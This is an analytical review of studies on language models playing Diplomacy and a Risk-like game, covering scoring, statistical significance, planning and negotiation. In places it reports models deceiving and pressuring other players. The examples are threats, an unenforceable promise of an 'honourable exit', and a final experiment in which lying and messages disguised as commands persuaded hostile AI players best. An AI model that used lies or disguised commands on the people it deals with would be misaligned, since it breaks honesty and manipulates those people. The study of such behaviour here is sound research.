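### Twenty games as France

Duffy and colleagues designed their benchmark to reduce this kind of luck. The tested model always plays France, and copies of Devstral-Small play the other six powers. Each tested model plays 20 games, which stop at the end of 1925 if nobody has won. Twenty games cost $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3.

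The researchers score each game with a formula that covers elimination, survival and victory:

Score = Y(alive) + SC + Y(max) − Y(win)

Y(alive) is the year the model is eliminated or, if it survives, 1925, the last possible year. SC is the number of centres it holds at that point. The last two terms apply only if the model wins, and add one point for each year by which it beats the 1925 deadline. The published averages all lie between 29 and 42, so the years evidently count from 1900, making 1925 worth 25 points.

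| Result for France | Years | Centres | Bonus for winning early | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Survives to 1925 with its original 3 centres | 25 | 3 | – | 28 |
| Survives to 1925 with 14 centres | 25 | 14 | – | 39 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

The 53 in the last row comes from the formula as printed, which gives a winner all 25 survival points even if the game ended in 1915. If the software counts only the years played, the score would be 15 + 18 + 10 = 43, and an early win would be worth no more than a late one.

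Either way, the formula values results differently from the game itself. A player who wins in 1925 gets only one point more than a player who finishes that year with 17 centres, even though Diplomacy counts only the first result as a win and the second player may have narrowly missed one.

The preprint by Duffy and colleagues lists the average scores of 12 models next to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The third column below shows the average score minus the 25 points a player gets for surviving to the end.

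| Model | Diplomacy score | Points above 25 | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 | 1420 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 14.1 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 14.0 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 7.8 | 1345 |
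| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 7.3 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 6.6 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 | 1340 |

The total scores understate the differences between the models. Gemma's 29.4 is 71 per cent of o3's 41.2, but most of each score comes from survival. If Gemma survived every game without winning any, it finished with 4.4 centres on average, little more than the three that France starts with. Subtracting the same survival points from o3's score leaves 16.2, nearly four times as many.

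o3 could have averaged 16.2 points without usually finishing with 16 centres. A player that won half its games in 1915 and ended the other half with four centres would have almost the same average. The top models' wide margins of error suggest that their results varied a good deal from game to game, as they would if some games were early wins. A count of wins would describe their play better than the average.

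### Which differences are real?

Duffy and colleagues don't define the ± figures in their table, but one of their tests indicates that they are 95 per cent margins of error. They report a difference of 0.65 points between o3 and Kimi-K2, with a p-value of 0.79, meaning that two equally good players would differ by at least that much in 79 per cent of such comparisons. Calculating the p-value from the ± figures gives 0.79 if they are 95 per cent margins of error, and a noticeably higher value if they are standard errors.

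On that reading, the benchmark can't separate the top six models. o3 leads sixth-place Llama-3.3-70B by 3.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4. Qwen3-235B, in seventh place, is clearly behind o3 but not clearly behind Llama-3.3-70B. The bottom five are well behind the top six. Among those five, only Gemma can be separated from the others, and its difference from Mistral-Small is barely larger than the margin of error.

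The benchmark results are enough to divide the models into stronger and weaker players, with one model in between, but not to rank them from 1 to 12. Duffy and colleagues suggest that more games or a later end date would separate the models better. More games would be expensive, because halving a margin of error takes four times as many. For o3, that would mean 80 games at a total cost of about $1,000.

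### Do larger models play better?

Duffy and colleagues conclude that playing strength clearly increases with model size. Their best evidence is that Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, beat Qwen3-30B, a model from the same family with 30 billion, by 3.8 points (margin of error 2.5). Gemma, the smallest model in the table with 12 billion parameters, came last.

The pattern is weaker across families. Duffy and colleagues sort their models into large, medium and small, and put Llama-3.3-70B in the small group. It beat two medium models, Command A and GPT-4.1-nano, by more than five points each. Command A has 111 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend only on where the team divided small models from medium ones. Two other medium models, Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored higher than Qwen3-235B, which is in the large group.

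Kimi-K2 looks like an exception only because of how the models were grouped. It has about a trillion parameters, so its high score fits the claim. Four of the 12 models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-nano) have no published size. Three of these are among the top four players, so nobody outside the companies that made them can tell whether size explains the best results. Other differences might explain them instead. For example, o3 and o4-mini produce long written reasoning before they answer, which could help a player compare several plans.

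Duffy and colleagues also found that models with higher Chatbot Arena ratings tended to score higher in Diplomacy. The correlation is 0.65, but with only 12 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The correlation between Arena ratings and Diplomacy scores comes almost entirely from the difference between two groups. The five models rated 1396 or more averaged 39.2 in Diplomacy, and the seven rated 1349 or less averaged 33.5. Within the lower-rated group, models with higher ratings tended to do worse. The two Llama models play well despite low ratings, while Mistral-Small has the highest rating of the seven and the second-lowest Diplomacy score. These seven ratings are close together, so the reversal may be chance, but a chat rating is still of little use for predicting which of two models in this group will play better.

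The paper also claims that strategic ability may level off at a relatively small model size, because the models' scores differ less than scores on other language benchmarks. This is hard to judge because the scoring formula adds the same 25 points to every surviving player's score, which would make the differences look small even if the models varied greatly in skill.

### What France against six Devstrals can't show

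The opponents are a more serious limitation than the formula. They are six copies of Devstral-Small, which the team chose for its prompt experiments because it made so many errors. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how quickly a model can conquer weak neighbours. The chat models of 2023 seem to have lacked this skill, but it doesn't require a model to survive an attack by a competent rival or to break up a dangerous alliance.

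A model's results may depend heavily on its opponents. Kimi-K2 was almost level with o3 in the benchmark, but in a game described in Duffy and colleagues' preprint, it played Turkey against o3's Russia, gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and had no centres left by the end of 1905. This is only one game, and the researchers picked it because it was striking. Still, a model that could collapse like this would keep its benchmark score, because no opponent in the benchmark plays like o3.

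Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one power, France, stopped the games early and used opponents that may not represent the full range of play. France is relatively comfortable to play because it sits in a corner of the map with only a few neighbours. Austria has to watch several borders from the first turn, so a model that expands well as France might not last long as Austria.

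The prompt also complicates the comparison, because every model in the benchmark gets the baseline version, and some play much better with the aggressive one. In September 2025, Every offered $1,000 in prizes in a contest to write the best prompts.

The paper is also unclear about how many models the team tested in each experiment. It mentions a benchmark of 13 models in one place and an evaluation of 16 in another. The list that follows the second figure names 24, and the score table has 12, including two that are not on the list, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B. The text describes the 24-billion-parameter models as the smallest and lowest scorers, although Gemma is smaller and scored lower. These discrepancies seem to be left over from different stages of the project. They don't invalidate the scores, but they make it unclear which results belong to which set of games.

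The score table leaves out every Claude model, as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the two that came closest to o3 in the tournament. The benchmark therefore confirms that o3 is strong but doesn't show whether the tournament ranked the other leading models accurately.

### Newer models in Diplomacy Arena

Diplomacy Arena has since filled some of these gaps. Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* describes it as the AI Diplomacy environment of Good Start Labs, the company that grew out of the project. CodeSOTA, a site that collects results from many benchmarks, lists scores for 15 models on its *Diplomacy Arena* page. Five of these models also have a score from the France benchmark.

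| Model | Diplomacy Arena | Score as France |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | – |
| o3 | 58% | 41.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 39.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | – |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 54% | – |
| GLM-4.6 | 53% | – |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% | 40.6 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 49% | – |
| o4-mini | 45% | 39.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 39.0 |
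| GPT-5-nano | 33% | – |
| AFM-4.5B | 31% | – |

The two sets of results rank the five shared models in nearly the same order, with only Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changing places. Random rankings would agree at least this closely about once in 24 tries. The gaps are much wider in Diplomacy Arena, where Llama 4 Maverick is 20 percentage points behind o3. As France, it was 2.2 points behind, well within the margin of error. The France benchmark may have put these models in roughly the right order without enough games, or good enough opponents, to confirm it.

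The percentages are hard to interpret because CodeSOTA doesn't explain how they were calculated or give the number of games, the opponents or a margin of error. The 15 scores average 49.5 per cent, which is too high for them to be shares of games won in an evenly matched field, since seven players would average about 14 per cent. Each score may be the share of opponents that a model finished ahead of, which would average about 50 per cent, but a rescaled point score could give a similar average.

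CodeSOTA also uses the best public result for each model. This favours models with several results, since the best of several attempts is usually better than a typical one. The top five are separated by one or two points and CodeSOTA gives no margin of error, so their order means very little.

The two lowest scores belong to GPT-5-nano and AFM-4.5B, both small models, which fits the idea that very small models play badly. But Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored below several models that are probably smaller, so size is again only a rough guide to how well a model plays.

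The most surprising result is that o3 scores so close to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months later, in November 2025. The three are within three points of one another. Newer models improved greatly on coding and mathematics tests over those months. Either those improvements did little for Diplomacy, or the differences are too small for this measure to detect. The list has no models from 2026, so it can't show whether the next generation did better.

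## How far do they get without a planning engine?

Nearly all the games described so far set chat models against one another, so the winner may only be the best of a weak field. Few studies have tested chat models against anything stronger. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) ran full-press games against Cicero, both with a bare language model and with a more elaborate player built around that model. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models against a system trained for Diplomacy, but in games without messages. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with a human, but each played alone against six countries that never moved.

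None of the three studies includes full-press games between off-the-shelf models and people. The nearest substitute is a simpler conquest game from 2026.

### Richelieu: goals, memory and self-play

Richelieu has no planning engine; the language model (GPT-4 in the main tests) chooses the orders. Guan and colleagues instead broke each turn into steps. The model first judges which players are allies or enemies and what each wants, then sets a goal for the turn, such as containing a country that is growing too strong. The team added the goal-setting step because language models tended to go for short-term gains and ignore threats from distant countries.

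Next, Richelieu searches its memory for past turns with a similar position and goal. Each stored turn has a score for how well its goal worked out, and the model uses these scores to revise its plan. During negotiation it works through a list of questions, including whether the other player is lying and whether to deceive that player. It then writes its orders.

Copies of Richelieu filled the memory by playing all seven countries against one another. These games added to the examples available to the language model but did not change the model itself. The benefit eventually levelled off, as Guan and colleagues had expected, because the retrieved examples become nearly identical as the memory grows.

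The team tested Richelieu against Cicero in two kinds of game, one with four Richelieu players and three Cicero players, and the other with three Richelieu players and four Cicero players. On average, a Richelieu player won 6.8 per cent of the time and a Cicero player 6.1 per cent. Guan and colleagues say they typically play 1,000 rounds per test. If they did so for each arrangement, luck could explain a difference of this size. Richelieu's lead is clearer if draws in which a player held the most centres also count, at 15.2 per cent to Cicero's 13.0. Richelieu was therefore about as strong as Cicero in these games, and perhaps slightly stronger.

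The team also started with the bare language model and added the parts one at a time, with three copies playing against four copies of Cicero. A player counts as "defeated" here if it was eliminated or another player won the game.

| Version | Won | Most centres in a draw | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 0.7% | 94.6% |
| + judging the other players | 0.7% | 1.2% | 87.5% |
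| + goals for the turn | 3.3% | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| + questions for negotiation | 3.8% | 5.8% | 57.3% |
| + reflection on past turns | 5.2% | 6.6% | 48.7% |
| + memory from self-play | 6.7% | 8.5% | 44.4% |

Without any additions, the language model won about one game in 250. The biggest improvement came from setting goals, which is a form of planning. The negotiation questions raised the win rate by only half a percentage point, but they also lowered the defeat rate by eight percentage points. The order of the additions may matter, since goals might have helped less if the model had not already been judging the other players.

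Extra steps don't automatically make a language model play better. Guan and colleagues also played Richelieu against AutoGPT, a general program that lets a language model split a task into smaller ones and work through them. AutoGPT won 1.6 per cent of the time and Richelieu 9.1 per cent.

Richelieu's success calls for some caution. Guan and colleagues report that it also beat Cicero in games without messages, by about 10 per cent on a tournament scoring system. But when Xu and colleagues built an agent using Richelieu's prompting techniques, it did so badly in no-press games that they left it out of their main comparison. This wasn't a full replication, since they describe the agent as purely prompt-based and don't mention a memory from self-play. It may also have used a weaker language model.

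### DipLLM: one unit at a time

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to choose orders in no-press games. The resulting player, DipLLM, chooses orders for one unit at a time. Each prompt contains the position, the orders it has already chosen that turn, and a list of possible orders for the next unit.

This makes the choice far more manageable. A player with ten units and 20 possible orders for each has about 10 trillion combinations to choose from, but DipLLM only has to choose from a list of 20 ten times. In mathematical terms, it splits the probability of a full set of orders into a product:

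π(a₁, a₂, …, a_D | s) = π(a₁ | s) × π(a₂ | s, a₁) × … × π(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_D₋₁)

Here s is the position, D is the number of units and a₁ to a_D are their orders. The split loses nothing in principle, because any set of probabilities over combined orders can be written this way. In practice, the model has to choose a good first order before it has chosen the others. For example, if it sends an army into Trieste, it must then order the support that makes the attack work.

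The training was meant to teach this. DipNet, the 2019 network that imitates human moves, played games to provide positions. A search program closely related to Cicero's then estimated the value of up to 50 sets of orders per position. Xu and colleagues trained the language model to give the orders that the search preferred, by maximising the average of

log π(a_d | s, a₁, …, a_d₋₁) × exp(Q_d)

where Q_d is the estimated value of the order for unit d, including its effect on the orders that follow. Because of the exponential, the training gives much more weight to orders with a high value. DipLLM can therefore play without a planning engine, but it learned from the output of one.

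To test both changes, Xu and colleagues had versions of the same small model each play one country against six copies of DipNet. The scoring is the same as in Cicero's league, so an equal share is 14.3 per cent.

| How the model chose orders | Trained for Diplomacy? | Score | Won | Defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units at once | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| All units at once | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
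| One unit at a time | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| One unit at a time | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

Choosing each unit's order separately, without any training, raised the model's score from almost nothing to more than two thirds of an equal share. Much of its weakness must have come from having to produce a whole set of orders at once. A larger chat model might gain less, since it starts with fewer problems of this kind. Training also helped a great deal, but only when combined with the unit-by-unit method.

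In a mixed field of trained systems, all playing without search to save computing time, DipLLM scored 23.0 per cent and Cicero 20.8. Xu and colleagues report that DipLLM still won more than a seventh of its games against six copies of Cicero with search turned on.

DipLLM did less well in a test in the paper's appendix, winning 13.1 per cent of games against Cicero, though its score of 16.7 per cent was above an equal share. (The text of the appendix names DipNet as the opponent, but the table names Cicero, and DipLLM scored far higher against DipNet elsewhere.) Adding a small amount of search still helped DipLLM, which had already learned from a planning engine, raising its score to 20.2 per cent and its win rate to 15.6 per cent.

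The appendix also has the most direct comparison with off-the-shelf models. In a field of DipLLM and three chat models, the win rates were 69.7 per cent for DipLLM, 13.9 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 10.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.8 for GPT-4o. It is unclear from the short description whether the chat models could also choose one order at a time. If they had to write all their orders at once, some of DipLLM's advantage came from the format. Even so, in games without negotiation, a small model trained for Diplomacy beat much larger ones by a wide margin.

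### What SPIN-Bench found

Yao and colleagues asked chat models questions to test what they understood about a position. Nearly all the models could tell where units were and which provinces were next to each other. They did much worse when asked which provinces a country could attack and how much support it would need. Those questions require a model to combine several facts about the map, as does planning even a simple attack.

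The team then gave each model an easy game. The model played France without negotiation, against six countries that never moved or built units, and had 20 years to win. OpenAI's o1-preview won in 7 years, a human in 8, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16. The other seven models failed to win. DeepSeek-R1 came closest with 16 centres, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached only 9. The paper appears to report a single game for each player, so small differences mean little, but most of these models evidently struggled to win even against passive opponents.

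In another set of games, two to five models shared the seven countries. Most models ran more than one country, so these were not normal games of Diplomacy. Yao and colleagues played each arrangement once without negotiation and once with it. The table shows how many centres the tested model held at the end of each game, in that order.

| Models in the game | Countries run by the tested model | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
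|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

In all four comparisons, o1 had 7 to 12 fewer centres with messages than without, while the other two models gained slightly on average. Each cell is only one game, so any single result could be luck, but four large drops probably aren't.

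In Yao and colleagues' four-model game, o1 attacked much less when the players could exchange messages. It ordered 64 attacks on occupied provinces without messages and only 12 with them, though part of this decline must be a result of having fewer units. The share of these attacks that succeeded rose from 44 to 83 per cent, and its ordinary moves also succeeded more often. Yao and colleagues suggest that the social interaction disrupted o1's reasoning, but a confused player should make more mistakes, and o1 made fewer. Negotiation may instead have led o1 to avoid wars that it could have won. According to the AI judge that labelled its messages, about nine promoted peace for every one that promoted conflict.

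Another possibility is that messages helped o1's opponents. Players who can talk may agree to stop the strongest player, who could otherwise defeat its neighbours one by one. We can't tell from the final centre counts whether o1 was peaceful or faced a coalition.

### Did friendship hold o3 back?

Duffy and colleagues found a similar pattern with o3, a later OpenAI model. In their France benchmark, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). When they repeated the benchmark without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

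Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other players still regarded o3 favourably when it had a large army, which was much less true of Kimi-K2. They suggest that good relationships can slow a player down by making it reluctant to take its friends' territory. Without messages, o3 has no such obligations and can make full use of its better play.

The evidence for this is thin. The lead is statistically significant only without messages, but that doesn't mean the two leads differ significantly from each other. The p-values imply margins of error of about 2.6 points without messages and 4.8 with them. The lead was about 2.5 points smaller with messages, but the margin of error on that difference is more than 5 points, so messages may have had no effect on it.

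If the change is real, it could also have come from Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues give only the gap between the two models in the no-press games, so o3 may have played equally well in both versions while Kimi-K2 benefited from talking. In one full-press game, Kimi-K2 used threats, which it could not have made without messages, to get Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw its armies, and later invaded.

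The friendship ratings don't settle the question either, because they record how the other players saw o3, and the explanation depends on whether o3 passed up captures because of how it saw them. Researchers could test this by measuring how often o3 took a centre from a player it had labelled an ally when it had a good chance to, and comparing that rate with its behaviour in similar positions without messages.

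### A conquest game against people

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people play against recent models in a game based on Risk, a board game in which players fight over territories by rolling dice. Their version has four players and only 12 territories. Each player has a secret objective, to control two particular regions, and can see only its own territories and those next to them. Players take turns, and can open one private conversation per turn. They can also send troops to help an opponent. As in Diplomacy, nothing enforces their agreements.

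Forty students and staff from the researchers' university played 82 games in total, each against three AI opponents. An AI then took the human's place in games replayed from the same starting positions.

| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Human | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |
| Mixture of six models | 22.0% |

With four equal players, each would win 25 per cent. The difference between the humans and Gemini has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so they could be equally good or one could be clearly better. O'Neill and colleagues also estimated each player's strength from all the human and mixed-AI games, and found that people were comparable to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, and stronger than the study's three weaker models.

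An AI player's win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent when it was not allowed to negotiate. The best models of early 2026 could therefore keep up with ordinary people in a game that depended partly on making deals.

This doesn't mean that chat models would keep up in Diplomacy. O'Neill and colleagues designed their game to require less planning, and they argue that Diplomacy depends more on strategic calculation than on how players work together. Their players choose one action at a time from a short list and see the result before choosing the next. A Diplomacy player has to commit a dozen units at once, on a map with 75 regions, without knowing what the six other players are about to do, and this is the part of the game that chat models have the most trouble with.

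The human opponents were also less experienced than Cicero's, who were regular players in a Diplomacy league. The participants were playing an unfamiliar game, and most played only a few times. So the result is decent evidence that strong models can bargain with people, but only weak evidence about how they would do against experienced Diplomacy players.

### Does reasoning count as planning?

Reasoning models such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 write a long series of intermediate steps before answering, whereas the older chat models in these studies, such as GPT-4o, begin their answer almost immediately. Developers train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. In Diplomacy, such a model can consider an attack on Trieste, find that a unit in Vienna could support the defence, and look for a way to prevent that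 support.

Reasoning seems to help. When they played DipLLM without messages, o3-mini and R1 won far more often than GPT-4o. The fairest comparison is between two closely related versions of Grok 4.1 Fast in the conquest game, where the reasoning version did about as well as people and the non-reasoning version did worse. The benefit isn't consistent, though. In SPIN-Bench, GPT-4o conquered the six passive countries, while R1, o3-mini and o1-mini did not.

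The distinction between the two kinds of model is also less clear in practice. The harness used by Duffy and colleagues prompts every model to reason about its moves before listing its orders, so even an older model writes out some reasoning. This may be one reason Kimi-K2, which its developer released as a model without extended reasoning, scored almost as well as o3.

A model is planning in the ordinary sense, without a separate program, if it uses the text it writes to compare several sets of orders, predict how rivals will respond to each, and choose on that basis. Longer text alone isn't enough, since a model can also write a page justifying the first move it generated.

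Even when a chat model really plans, it is much less thorough than a planning engine. The search that produced DipLLM's training data considered up to 50 sets of orders, revised its predictions 256 times for each position, and used a trained network to estimate who was ahead. A chat model may compare two or three plans in words, get a border wrong in one of them, and judge the resulting positions by general impressions. DipLLM writes no reasoning before it gives an order, but it beat o3-mini and R1 because its training had taught it which orders tend to work.

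## How do the models negotiate, persuade and form coalitions?

A player that plans badly can still do well if its neighbours help it or leave it alone, and in full press it can ask them to. Chat models readily make such requests, but it is harder to tell whether their messages change what other players do, and whether several weak players can combine against a strong one.

### What the messages do

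Models often combine several tactics in a single message. In their preprint, Duffy and colleagues print a message of about 90 words that contains proposed moves for both sides, reassurance and a threat. In Fall 1906, Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy to pull its army in Tyrolia back to Trieste and its army in Venice back to Rome. In return, Kimi-K2 offered to move a French army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. It threatened "war with a French boot on your throat" if Italy refused.

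The "concession" should have given Italy very little reassurance, because it would move the French army from Piedmont, which borders one Italian centre (Venice), to Tuscany, which borders two (Venice and Rome). Italy complied anyway, and Kimi-K2 later planned its attack on Rome from Tuscany.

Players also trade news about one another. By Fall 1905, Kimi-K2's Turkey was losing to o3's Russia and had only a fleet in Syria left. o3 offered it "an honourable exit", and peace in any future games, if it disbanded the fleet. Kimi-K2 accepted, and also told o3 that Italy had been asking for help in Greece and seemed desperate to take Albania before Austria could.

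Neither side could have carried out this plausible-sounding deal. The rules don't let a player voluntarily disband a unit during a movement turn, and o3 couldn't have kept a promise to be generous in future games because the models remember nothing from one game to the next.

Some threats come without a demand. DeepSeek's R1 opened a tournament game with "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", according to Every. Unlike Kimi-K2's ultimatum to Italy, this message gave its target no way to avoid the attack.

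People publish messages like these because they are striking. Researchers have to label thousands of messages to learn what players usually write and whether it helps them.

### Eight tactics in human games

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) first studied human players. They took 4,000 games from webDiplomacy, which also supplied Cicero's training data, and labelled every message for eight tactics, allowing more than one per message. They then compared each player's tactics with the number of centres that player gained or lost by the end of the year.

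| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained | Effect after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses a move by the sender or recipient | 0.24 | +0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust between the two | 0.20 | +0.41 |
| Reasoning | Justifies a move or guesses at future ones | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news of a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
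| Apologies | Expresses regret for a past move | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliments | Praises or greets the recipient | 0.15 | +0.01 |
| Reassurance | Comforts the recipient about their position | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | Shares the sender's opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The labels came from a judge model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. To check it, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages themselves. They measured agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1:

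AC1 = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the share of labels on which two labellers agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three researchers' scores with one another averaged 0.68. The judge's agreement with them was moderate on average, and higher than that of paid online workers who had labelled the same messages.

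Li and colleagues chose the agreement statistic AC1 because some tactics are rare, which makes the usual statistics too low. But AC1 can be too high for rare tactics. If 5 per cent of messages contained an apology, a judge that always answered "no" would score 0.95 without finding any. The judge's high agreement on apologies and compliments is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Its labels for personal thoughts were the least reliable.

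All eight correlations are positive but small. The strongest, 0.24, is for talk about moves, which means that whether a player discussed moves accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in centres gained. The team also trained programs to predict from all the tactics together whether a player would gain centres. The programs were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

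The results are also suspicious because every tactic seems to help, including apologizing. This is probably because people who write more use more of every tactic. The number of sentences a player sent had a correlation of at least 0.83 with the use of each tactic, so the first column may mostly show that talkative players do well.

The last column comes from a regression that controls for the amount of writing. A positive number means that players who used a tactic more tended to gain more centres. Only game moves and rapport still have a clear positive effect. Apologies and compliments make no difference, and the other four tactics are associated with losses. These results don't fit Li and colleagues' conclusion that appeals to logic and credibility work best and that players distrust appeals to emotion. Reasoning, their only logical tactic, has a negative effect, and rapport, which they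 class as emotional, has the second-largest positive effect.

None of this shows that the messages caused the gains. A player with a willing ally and a good attack available has more moves to discuss, and a player may send a lot of reassurance because an alliance is in trouble. The team's comparison of winners and losers has the same problem. Among players with five centres, those who went on to win used about 20 tactics a year and those who lost used 12.5. Holding more centres therefore can't be the only reason winners use more tactics, but players with equal centres can still have very different prospects.

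Players can also win without persuasive messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero consistently beat people through strategy, although it had difficulty persuading them. Talk about moves could still affect results in games between people, but the correlations can't establish that it does.

### How model messages differ from human ones

In the second half of their study, Li and colleagues had models write the next reply in 1,000 negotiations from the human games. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Magistral, and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Each saw the board, the earlier conversation and the previous orders, but didn't play the games.

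The judge labelled the replies, and the team divided each label by the number of sentences. This gave every model an average rate for each tactic, m₁ to m₈, to compare with the human rates, h₁ to h₈:

Distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₈ − h₈)²]

Magistral was closest to the human players. The Llama model trained on R1's reasoning was furthest from them, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models matched people poorly on reassurance and personal thoughts.

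The distance partly reflects message length. In the formula Li and colleagues print, each label is 0 or 1 and is divided by the number of sentences in the message. A one-sentence message that proposes a move scores 1 for game moves, while a four-sentence message that makes the same proposal and then praises the alliance scores 0.25. Two players who negotiate in much the same way could look different because one writes longer messages.

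The sample messages also differ in ways that don't depend on the formula. The human players joke, hedge and change their minds. One asks for support into Budapest, then admits that this would help only himself that turn and tells his ally to use a better option if there is one. The models write more formally and sound more certain. They tend to affirm the partnership in stock phrases such as "Let us continue to work together", and rarely express doubt or mention a conflict of interest. The human player's admission weakens his request, which may make the rest of his message easier to believe.

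The team then trained each model further on 18,420 messages that human players had sent in turns after which they had gained centres. The models' use of tactics became more like the human players', most clearly in rapport, compliments and apologies, but still differed in reassurance and personal thoughts. The model that had differed most from the human players changed the most.

These changes were small, and a separate count of the models' words gave mixed results. For example, words about credibility and relationships had a rate of 0.317 in the human messages. Training lowered Llama's rate from 0.455 to 0.438, but the other two models, which also started above the human rate, moved slightly further from it.

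A model can also sound more like a Diplomacy player without making better proposals. As an example of improvement, Li and colleagues cite a message in which the retrained R1-style model promises to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg. Both moves are impossible, since neither pair of provinces is adjacent and the army can't be convoyed to Moscow, which has no coast. The judge checks only whether a message discusses a move, so an impossible plan counts as much as a good one. Li and colleagues did not test whether the retrained models won more games.

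All three models are also far smaller than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writing one reply is only part of negotiating. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, people and recent models bargained throughout whole games, which gives a better idea of how strong models make deals.

| Behaviour | Humans | Mixture of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
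| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops to the other player, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Separate agreements per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |

The paper's introduction gives 73.5 per cent for the first human figure, which would widen the gap. The models nearly always reached a deal, and promised to send troops six to eight times as often as people did. Sending troops to an opponent is risky because the opponent can later use them against the sender.

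The models can bargain harder when told to. With a prompt to demand better terms, they accepted 51.5 per cent of deals without a counteroffer, down from 68.5 per cent, and their win rate rose from 22.2 to 30.9 per cent. A prompt to seek more troops from opponents raised the win rate by the same amount. So the models' generosity was at least partly a habit that a few sentences could change, and it lost them games. But their opponents were other models with the same habit, and a demanding player might gain less against people, who are more willing to walk away from a deal.

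### Persuading a hostile power

Duffy and colleagues tested negotiation in a difficult case, in which every other power already regarded the player as an enemy. They used critical state analysis, replaying a single phase many times from the same position in Spring 1920. The isolated player had one phase of negotiation to improve its standing.

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini took turns as the persuader, an isolated player, and Mistral-Small played all the others. The team told the persuader which method to use and ran 20 trials of each. A trial counted as a success with a given power if that power raised its rating of the persuader from Enemy to Unfriendly or better.

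Lying and apologising worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness or empathy, which had almost no effect. Messages disguised as commands worked best. R1 and Gemini were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed any ratings through ordinary persuasion.

Even lies usually failed, succeeding only 11 per cent of the time according to Duffy and colleagues. With only 20 trials, a method that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to 16 per cent. Each trial involved several hostile powers, which adds some information, but they were all copies of the same model reacting to the same situation. The experiment is good evidence that none of the ordinary methods worked reliably, but weaker evidence of how they rank.

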